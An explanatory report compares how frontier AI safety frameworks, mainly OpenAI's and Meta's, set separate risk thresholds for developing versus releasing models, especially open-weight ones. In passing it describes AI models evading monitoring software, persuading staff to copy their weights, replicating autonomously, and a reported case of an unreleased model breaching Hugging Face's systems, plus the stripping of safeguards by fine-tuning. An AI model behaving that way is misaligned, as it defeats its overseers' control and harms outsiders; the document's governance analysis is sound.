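# Separate development and release thresholds in safety frameworks for open-weight models

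## What does it mean to set separate thresholds for building a model and for releasing it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for what they will do if a model proves dangerous, and some of these rules set separate risk thresholds for development and release. The release threshold is the level of risk at which the company must either withhold a model or add safeguards before releasing it. The development threshold, usually higher, is the level at which the company must either stop training and building the model or add safeguards before continuing. If a model's risk falls between the two, the company can develop it and use it internally, but must withhold it from outsiders or release it only in a restricted form.

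The distinction matters most for companies that publish a model's weights (or parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model. In an open-weight release, the company lets anyone download the weights, and it cannot take back the copies afterwards.

### From training to open weights

Five stages cover most of the paths a model takes between its first training run and public release, and many models never reach the last one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its rules for severe risks, revised in April 2026, has a similar series of levels.

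During training, the people with access to a model are the engineers building it. Meta also counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and testing as development. The developer can still undo nearly everything by stopping the run, going back to an earlier saved copy, changing the data or deleting the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends filtering hazardous material out of the training data. This has a lasting effect because nobody can later reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But if a thief copies the weights and posts them online, the result is an open-weight release that the developer can't undo.

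Next comes internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, for example to write software or to help with research on its successor. The developer can withdraw access within minutes and log every request, but it cannot so easily take back work the model has already done, such as code that now runs elsewhere in the company. A model that stops at this stage is an internal-only model. Meta counts use by its own personnel as one kind of deployment, so a ban on all deployment would cover internal use. Many readers take "deploying" a model to mean making it available to customers, and would read the same ban as allowing internal use.

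Many developers then give access to a few outsiders, such as security firms, academic testers, or a small percentage of a product's users. These people normally use the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor them and revoke their access. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI took this approach with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some developers instead let approved users download the weights, and must then rely on those users to act in good faith and keep the weights secure.

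In a closed release, the public uses the model through a product or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can filter requests and answers, limit how fast anyone uses the model, close accounts, and quickly replace a faulty version. Customers mostly cannot modify the model, but some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use it to override a hosted model's safeguards.

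Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), because the developer no longer controls the copies after release. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. The developer also cannot see who is using the model, or for what. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. People who misuse such a model don't need this skill themselves, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the very largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

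### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance which severe risks it will test its most capable models for, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do when a model exceeds that level. OpenAI already had one when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had voluntarily promised to publish theirs. The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI).

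Each company committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to check how close its models come to them. It also committed to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the international scientific report on AI safety, welcoming this as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe, and saying that regulation would have to accompany it.

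The pledge leaves open whether a company should set one threshold for both developing and deploying a model or a separate threshold for each. It uses "develop" and "deploy" together but defines neither, though it does define "frontier AI" and "home governments". Signatories commit to assessing risks before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". A company could read the pledge as setting a single threshold beyond which it will neither develop nor deploy a model. It could also reason that keeping a model in-house is a mitigation that brings the risk back below the threshold, and continue developing it.

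Companies have mostly kept their promise to publish safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted twelve that published or updated one during 2025. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list from a non-profit that tests AI models, still showed six signatories of the promise without a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading American developers but judged that they had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

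### From a threat scenario to a tier

Most of the work in a framework is turning a vague fear into a test. Meta, for example, starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes huge financial losses. Its experts then write threat scenarios, which describe who might cause the outcome, by what steps, and what role a model would play. From each scenario they derive enabling capabilities, which are what the model would need to be able to do, such as mapping a large network or evading intrusion-detection software. They choose tests only after identifying these capabilities.

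Cheap tests come first. Meta treats them as sensitive detectors: a model that fails simple hacking puzzles is unlikely to be much help with a real intrusion, and the testers can stop there. A model that does well moves on to harder and more realistic trials, which may include red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. At the end, named officials place the model in a tier, and the tier determines what the company may do next. (Meta has three tiers, "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical".)

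One of the more demanding trials is the uplift study, which measures how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. Researchers give one group the model and a control group only existing resources, and compare the results. If 30 of 100 people complete the task with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. The measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group may use. Meta allows it existing AI models as well as textbooks and the internet, so the same model would show less uplift in a study a year later, once better tools had become common.

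Marginal risk applies the same comparison to release decisions. It is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models this way, against closed models and older technology such as web search, and found the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse. A model might give a novice great uplift over a library and still add little marginal risk if an equally able model is already free to download. Tse and colleagues accept the measure but point out that each release in a series can look harmless compared with the one before, while the total risk rises substantially.

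### Risk before and after safeguards

Developers who follow this method assess a model twice. Pre-mitigation risk is the risk the model poses without safeguards. Testers estimate it with a version that does not refuse harmful requests and has good tools, because they want an upper bound on what a malicious user could do with the model. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards such as refusal training, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and access controls on the weights. At Meta, the pre-mitigation result sets the risk tier, and the residual result informs the decision to deploy.

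A model's residual risk depends on its stage of development or release as much as on the model itself. If a developer relies on refusal training, a filter and account monitoring, all three work together in a closed release. If the developer publishes the weights, the filter and monitoring don't cover copies that other people run, and the refusal training lasts only until someone removes it. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can remove it, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that estimates of its residual risk are less certain.

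Keeping the model inside the company cuts the risk of misuse much further, because only employees can use it. It does less to prevent loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta expects loss of control to be about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind.

### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose a company that usually publishes its models' weights has just trained a model, Larch. In an uplift study, moderately skilled people using a version of Larch that never refuses break into a mock corporate network far more often than people using the best public tools, so Larch has crossed the release threshold. The company's testers then consider whether continuing to develop Larch could cause a disaster before its release. They find that Larch cannot evade the software that monitors it or do the company's research unaided,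 and the security team is confident that it can prevent theft of the weights. Larch has therefore not crossed the development threshold.

The company may therefore keep training, fine-tuning, and studying Larch, let its programmers use it, and build a successor from what it has learned, but it may not publish the weights. A strict release threshold bars any release until a new assessment puts Larch in a lower tier, while a conditional one allows release once safeguards have reduced the residual risk enough. Filters and account checks might achieve that for a closed release while doing nothing to reduce the risk from published weights. Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate options for models whose risk is tolerable only with safeguards, such as giving access to vetted researchers, or offering the model through an API while the developer evaluates a release of the weights.

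Larch's status under either threshold can change. Another round of training could give it the ability to evade its monitors, and the company would then have to stop or satisfy itself that new safeguards were sufficient before developing it further. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model, the marginal risk of releasing Larch falls, and the company can argue that it no longer has a reason to hold the model back.

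Defenders of the gap between the two thresholds, where Larch falls, can argue that it is principled because release reaches everyone and is permanent, whereas a developer can stop building at any time. Sceptics will answer that a model can be stolen, or its developer can lose control of it, before any release, and that the gap conveniently lets a company keep the commercial and scientific value of a model it considers too dangerous for anyone else to hold.

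The release threshold keeps the weights of a model like Larch off the internet, but it does not determine which employees may use the unreleased model, which of the company's systems it may operate without supervision, how well the company must guard the weights, or whether any public authority should know that the model exists. Unless other rules or the law settle these questions, the company decides them alone.

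## Where did the two-threshold design come from?

The two-threshold design goes back at least to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul commitments. OpenAI gave each model a risk score, and set one maximum score for releasing a model and a higher one for continuing to develop it. It acknowledged that other organisations had already published "Responsible Scaling Policies", a kind of safety framework that Anthropic had introduced that September. Anthropic had built its policy around levels of safeguards instead.

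### The December 2023 rule

The beta covered only catastrophic risks, which it defined as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, acquire resources and do AI research without people directing it.

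Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In cybersecurity, a low-risk model helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation, while a medium-risk model made skilled attackers much faster. A high-risk model could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets on its own, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. A critical-risk model could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. OpenAI called these levels speculative and expected to refine them.

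OpenAI planned to run the same tests on different versions of every model to give it a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation score in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would include versions they had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. They would repeat the tests before, during and after training, and whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Both limits applied to the post-mitigation score. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", OpenAI wrote, and only those scoring "high" or below could be developed further. One category was enough to trigger a limit, so a model that scored high only for persuasion could not be deployed.

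A model that still scored high after safeguards, like the imaginary model Larch, could therefore stay in development but not reach users. Good enough safeguards could bring a dangerous model's score under either limit. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard. It also required that, by the time a model's pre-mitigation score reached high in any category, security be strong enough to keep people from stealing the model and so escaping its safeguards.

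OpenAI illustrated the development limit with a hypothetical example. Its staff discover a much better prompting technique, and new estimates suggest that a model in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would then have to stop training the model until it had safeguards to keep its risk score at "high", and tighten security against any attacker who might now want the model. It could still do work that made the model safer. The limit therefore applied to forecasts as well as test results, which matters because testing a finished model is too late to prevent its development.

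OpenAI did not argue at length for putting the development limit one level above the release limit, but its descriptions of critical risk suggest a reason. A model at that level of autonomy might copy itself past the company's security, survive on its own, or improve itself in a runaway cycle. A model with critical-risk hacking abilities could attack OpenAI's infrastructure, and one proposed persuasion test measured whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights. These dangers can arise before customers have access. The reason is weaker for CBRN threats, because much of the danger comes from outsiders using the model, and halting development mainly protects against theft.

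Neither limit clearly covered internal use. OpenAI defined deployment as the various ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", and development as activities that enhance it. An engineer who used a high-risk model to write ordinary company software would arguably be doing neither. Meta's definition of deployment closes this gap by including use by its own personnel.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would recommend what to do in each case, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary, called the framework better than expected but the critical thresholds too high, because a mistake at that level might be impossible to recover from. It also warned that the framework depended on the company following its spirit.

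### What the April 2025 version changed

In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described both limits as current. Two months later, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced them. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, explaining that they had played no operational role, and redefined the remaining two, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

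OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The requirements differ by category.

| Category | At High | At Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
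| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

A misaligned model might cause harm on its own initiative, without a malicious user. For cybersecurity, OpenAI added an intermediate step that the beta had lacked, requiring protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It added no such step for AI self-improvement, although a model at that level would by definition be doing the company's own research. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, pointed out that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The development threshold therefore required OpenAI to stop development until someone set the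 conditions for continuing.

The biggest loss was the post-mitigation score. OpenAI called its old method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and decided to assess each safeguard directly. The old method had a weakness, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will do badly in a test of dangerous abilities even if a determined user could get round the refusals. It suited the development limit even less, because running a model on an isolated computer doesn't change its score on a hacking test. The Safety Advisory Group now judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this as a stronger requirement. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because whether safeguards are sufficient is more open to dispute than whether a model exceeded a maximum score.

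Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with high raw capabilities if safeguards reduced its score to medium. The change removed the fixed score that the safeguarded model had to reach. Fortune (2025) overstated the difference when it reported that a company that had refused to release anything above medium risk would now consider releasing high-risk models with precautions.

OpenAI also changed which abilities could stop development. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could escape despite the company's security, or survive and replicate by itself. Version 2 moved autonomous replication to its "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. Of the abilities in the old autonomy category, only automating AI research could still stop development. In biology, the beta had classed a model as critical if it enabled *anyone* to create a known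 threat. Version 2 reserves Critical for models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making one without human help.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI lowered the bar. The beta required a model to find and exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever do. Version 2 changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and under this wording OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, as its first Critical model. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, relying instead on its usage policies and investigations of misuse, and added nuclear and radiological threats to the research categories.

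Version 2 also dropped some of the procedures for detecting a crossed threshold, including the rule to retest when effective computing power doubles. OpenAI instead chooses a suitable checkpoint for testing during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The beta promised independent audits of the scores, but in version 2 outside evaluators test a model if OpenAI decides it needs deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". These changes weaken the development threshold more than the release threshold, because a training run, unlike a release, gives the company no obvious occasion to run its tests.

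### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also introduced a clause on marginal risk. It lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another leading developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. Such a system raises the danger whatever OpenAI does and makes OpenAI's own precautions less effective. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a system exists and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

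Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause concerns how strong the safeguards must be and does not remove the need for them. But its wording is broader than Fortune's reading because it is not limited to safeguards for release. OpenAI could also relax the safeguards it requires while developing a Critical model.

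The condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay "more protective" than the rival's is weakest when the rival has published its weights. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so almost any closed product would meet the condition. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen. Tse and colleagues' warning about small risks adding up over a series of releases applies here too.

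### The rewrite of 2026

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less definite. The company wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

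OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 version of its safety framework by the end of November 2026. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still directed readers to that version. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the rating came from the company's safety framework, so OpenAI was still using the old levels. The release also shows that OpenAI can offer a Critical model outside the company if it considers the safeguards adequate.

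OpenAI has changed its practice without formally moving either threshold. Since August it has required extra monitoring whenever it tests a model that is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and can use software tools, or trains one by reinforcement learning (rewarding the behaviour it wants). OpenAI had rated Sol High, so controls on development now begin below the Critical level at which version 2 calls for a halt. In September it argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually resemble safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear companies make about risk, but acknowledges that AI has not reached that standard.

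OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment. Internal deployment is now a separate stage, which it was not in the beta. On 30 November the company called on leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). That would replace one stopping point near the top of the scale with a series of them. So far it is a proposal to the industry, and version 2 remains the standard for judging OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the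 European Union, is not the promised rewrite, because OpenAI has described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for that document.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind: one level, two standards

Anthropic and Google DeepMind took a different approach. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2024 and 2025, a model that reached a given capability threshold had to meet both a security standard, to protect the weights against theft, and a deployment standard, to protect against misuse. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in May 2024, likewise attaches security and deployment measures to its "critical capability levels". Neither company needed a higher tier of danger to set rules for models still in development, because the security measures already applied to them.

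OpenAI would rate a model High if it gave people with basic scientific training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The company could keep developing the model under High-level security controls, but would need safeguards against misuse before offering it to outsiders. At Anthropic, the same ability called for the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security and deployment standards. If the weights were secure but the filters against misuse were not ready, the two structures would give the same result, because both companies could keep the model in-house but neither could sell it.

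OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ when the filters are ready but the security is not. OpenAI's rules for High require the controls but don't order a halt to development without them. Anthropic pledged to pause training of comparably capable models if it could meet neither the security standard nor an adequate interim one, though it removed that pledge in a 2026 rewrite. Whether development stops under OpenAI's design therefore depends mainly on how dangerous the model is, while under Anthropic's it depended on whether the company could safeguard the model.

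The difference is smaller than it looks, since OpenAI also tied security to capability from the beginning. Under the paired design, any capability level that calls for strong weight security seems to rule out an open-weight release, even without an explicit rule against it, because a company cannot protect a model's weights from theft and also publish them. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's security controls at High.

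### Was the design made for open weights?

The beta does not discuss publishing weights. It mentions them as something to protect, and most of its safeguards, such as refusals, access limited to trusted users and monitoring for misuse, suit a model that runs on the developer's own servers. OpenAI sold access to its leading models at the time and kept their weights, so it was natural to assume this kind of deployment.

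By April 2025 OpenAI had begun to take open release into account, and it published the gpt-oss open-weight models that August. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lists releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it among the changes that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date. It also calls for testers to fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. The capability levels are the same for open and closed models, and OpenAI accounts for the difference when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

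That approval is very hard to get for a High model with public weights. OpenAI lists three arguments a company might make about malicious users: that they cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights defeats the last two, and the first holds only if the developer has kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model. If the developer did this thoroughly, the model might no longer be High. OpenAI's conditional release threshold is therefore nearly absolute for open weights, though the company never says so.

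Version 2 also assumes that mistakes can be corrected. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing, and lists the time to patch a known jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals) as one measure of how well they work. Neither a review nor a patch helps with copies of published weights.

A threshold that lets a developer build a model but not release it works only if the developer can keep the unreleased model from affecting outsiders. The Hugging Face breach showed that an unreleased model can affect them. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

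## How does Meta's framework separate release from development?

Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models when it wrote its first thresholds, whereas OpenAI wrote its first thresholds for models that stayed on its own servers. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) said that it intended to go on releasing models openly, but accepted that it might build a model too dangerous to release or even to develop further. The framework's instruction was "Do not release" for high-risk models and "Stop development" for critical-risk models. In April 2026 Meta replaced both instructions with permission to proceed under safeguards, and changed its tests so that more models would reach the critical tier.

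### The tiers of February 2025

Version 1.1 covered only catastrophic misuse in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In each area Meta named three outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model's tier depended on how much it would help someone carry out one of the scenarios.

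| Tier and instruction | What the model does for an attacker | Who may have access | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: "Release" | Gives no significant uplift | Depends on the release strategy | Choose mitigations to suit the test results and the release strategy |
| High: "Do not release" | Gives significant uplift, but does not enable any whole scenario | A core research team | Add mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate |
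| Critical: "Stop development" | Uniquely enables at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | A small number of experts | Pause, investigate, and resume only after identifying adequate mitigations |

Meta's framework set the release threshold at high risk and the development threshold at critical risk. The instruction for a high-risk model was "do not release", but Meta was then to reduce the risk to moderate, and it could release a moderate-risk model. Elsewhere in the document, Meta stated without qualification that it would not release a high-risk model externally. That ban probably lasted only while the risk stayed high, since there would be little point in reducing the risk if Meta could never release the model afterward.

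It is also unclear what Meta meant by release. Its definition included "closed deployment", a single category for models used by staff and models built into Meta's own products. Read literally, "Do not release" would have kept a high-risk model from Meta's employees as well as from the public. The statement about external release suggests a narrower ban, but Meta used "externally" only of outside partners and open publication, so a model running inside WhatsApp might not have counted. The access rule excluded both staff-wide use and use in products, because it limited a high-risk model to a core research team. Meta's researchers could have kept working on Larch, the imaginary hacking model, but its programmers could not have used it for everyday work.

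### Which harms counted

Meta included an outcome in the framework only if it met four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta could trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody could currently bring the outcome about at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using existing tools and resources.
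- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the effects at once, or would have no feasible way to prevent them once the outcome had occurred.

Meta's ransomware scenario, for example, described a fully automated attack on a network with state-of-the-art defences, carried out very quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market. An ordinary ransomware attack would not be net new, because criminals already break into companies and demand ransoms.

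Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes last longer than those based on capabilities, because capabilities change with the technology while the disasters people want to prevent stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had an ability with both good and bad uses. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made the related point that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after deployment.

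The drawback is that a danger without a written scenario cannot raise a model's tier. Meta promised periodic workshops to look for new outcomes, but in 2025 its list of outcomes left out automated AI research, which Meta treated only as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, could stop development over that ability.

### Uplift and unique enabling

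Version 1.1 used two standards to separate high from critical. A model gave significant uplift if it significantly improved performance on the key tasks needed for a catastrophe. It uniquely enabled a scenario if it was "an essential controlling factor", which Meta explained to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and a group of would-be attackers can manage all of them except the seventh. A model that halves the time they need for the first six steps gives them uplift, but they still cannot carry out the attack. The model would uniquely enable the attack if it completed the seventh step for them.

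Meta first tested whether a model had *all* the enabling capabilities for a scenario. If it did, and performed well enough on them, testers then examined whether it could uniquely enable the scenario. Meta set no numerical cut-off for either standard because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Experts would judge the evidence, and senior managers would approve the final assessment of uplift.

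The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected to both parts of this test in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), published three days after the framework itself. It said a model that helped with only one important step would not be subject to some of the mitigations. This is true of the critical tier, but the high tier could still cover such a model, since significant uplift on one key task might be enough.

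The group's other objection was that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Meta's definition suggests that its model would not count if another model would also enable the scenario, because the scenario could then occur without "this particular model". On that reading, the first company to build a dangerous model would have to stop, but a company that built an equally dangerous one a month later could continue.

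The definition is harder to apply when the rival keeps its model behind filters and account checks. For an attacker who cannot get past those safeguards, Meta's model, with published weights, would be the one that made the attack possible. An assessor who compared only the two models' capabilities would reach the opposite conclusion and approve the release. Meta did not state which comparison it intended.

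The two standards also overlap. Meta counted an outcome as net new if nobody could achieve it *at that cost*, so a model that makes an existing attack cheaper arguably enables something new. Every model that gives significant uplift would then count as uniquely enabling, and none would be left in the high tier. Meta could answer that each scenario has its own bar, so a model that lowers the cost only part of the way gives uplift without enabling the scenario. That answer works if the bar is precise, but Meta's cyber scenarios put it at "significantly less" than the black-market price, which leaves much to the assessor's judgment.

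A few months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) described tiers that rise in proportion to how useful a model is for carrying out a scenario. Under that approach, critical differs from high only in the amount of uplift, whereas Meta's wording made critical a different kind of contribution.

### What "Stop development" involved

If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would pause development and follow four steps:

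a. Put mitigations in place to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as possible.

b. Hold a threat-modelling exercise to find out whether other barriers still prevented the catastrophe.

c. If they did, add new scenarios covering those barriers to the framework, run the tests again and assign the model to the appropriate tier.

d. If they did not, keep looking for mitigations, and develop the model no further until adequate ones had been identified.

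The pause could apply before a catastrophe was possible, because each scenario described only an essential part of the path to one. Suppose a model can run a whole scam, from first contact to the victim's payment, but criminals still have no way to launder the money on a large scale. Meta could add a laundering scenario, find that the model cannot carry it out, lower the model's risk level to high and resume development.

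This would spare Meta from halting work over a disaster that could not yet happen. But Meta would be redrawing its development threshold just when that threshold had stopped one of its own projects. A barrier can also disappear later if somebody else builds the missing tool. While a model is in development, Meta can test it again and reverse its decision. It could not do that once the weights were published, so it matters that a model moved down at step c would land in the high tier, which still barred release.

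Step d set a low standard for resuming development, since Meta had only to *identify* adequate mitigations, not put them in place. The order of the steps is also odd, because the table of tiers classed a model as critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk, yet the first step was to mitigate it. The main text has a more sensible order, in which a model that uniquely enables a scenario is critical and development stops if mitigation fails.

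### A model nobody plans to release

Under the table's wording, Meta could almost never have applied the development threshold to an internal-only model. The threshold required a risk that Meta could not mitigate "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta included internal deployment among the release plans its assessors should consider, so the context for such a model would be internal use.

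Suppose Larch improves until it uniquely enables an attack on a corporate network, and Meta proposes to let only a dozen researchers use it, on an isolated system. The scenario involves malicious users, who cannot reach Larch. Unless Meta doubted its own researchers or expected someone to steal the weights, it could conclude that the risk was under control and continue development.

A company in that position could avoid "Stop development" by dropping first its planned open release, then the API, then wider use by staff. The critical tier would then work mostly as a second release threshold, and would stop development only if Meta insisted on releasing the model or could not secure it.

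Larch would not clearly belong in the high tier either, because Meta reserved that tier for models that do *not* enable any scenario. A model that uniquely enables one but is safely contained fits neither definition. Meta's assessors would presumably have rated it high, which seems sensible, but they would have had to depart from the text.

Keeping a model in-house protects against misuse, but not against harm the model causes on its own. Meta's framework left out loss of control, so it had no scenario in which an internal-only model acted dangerously without being misused. The Center for AI Policy criticised Meta for considering only misuse when experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend of 2025.

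### One release rule for open and closed models

Neither version of the framework has a separate tier or a lower risk limit for open weights. Under version 1.1, Meta could release a moderate-risk model in an app, to trusted partners or as weights anyone could download, but it could not release a high-risk model in any of these ways until the risk fell. The release method makes a difference when Meta tries to lower the risk.

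Version 1.1 listed four examples of mitigations: fine-tuning, misuse filtering with response protocols, sanctions screening with blocks on certain countries, and staged release. All four can work for a closed release, but fine-tuning and misuse filtering offer little protection once the weights are public. Meta can screen people who download the weights from its own site, but not those who get a copy from someone else. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends when the last stage begins.

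The same high-risk model might therefore qualify for a closed release but not an open one. In effect, Meta's framework sets a lower risk threshold for open weights, although it doesn't state one, much as OpenAI's safeguard rules nearly ban publishing the weights of a High model. An advantage is that the threshold would rise automatically if researchers invented safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A separate limit for open weights would protect better against an error in the assessment, which Meta could not correct after publication.

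### What changed in April 2026

Meta renamed its framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in version 2, dated 7 April 2026. According to the change log, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".

| Tier and instruction | What puts a model in the tier | When Meta may proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower: "Deploy" | It could not substantially contribute to any scenario, in development or after deployment | At once, with any further mitigations the deployment calls for |
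| High: "Deploy with mitigations" | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | After validating mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical: "Develop with Mitigations" | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed context | To deploy, the same condition as at high; to develop, only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

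A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, a much easier standard to meet than being an essential controlling factor. In the ten-step attack, speeding up six steps might count as a substantial contribution, even if the attackers could eventually succeed without the model.

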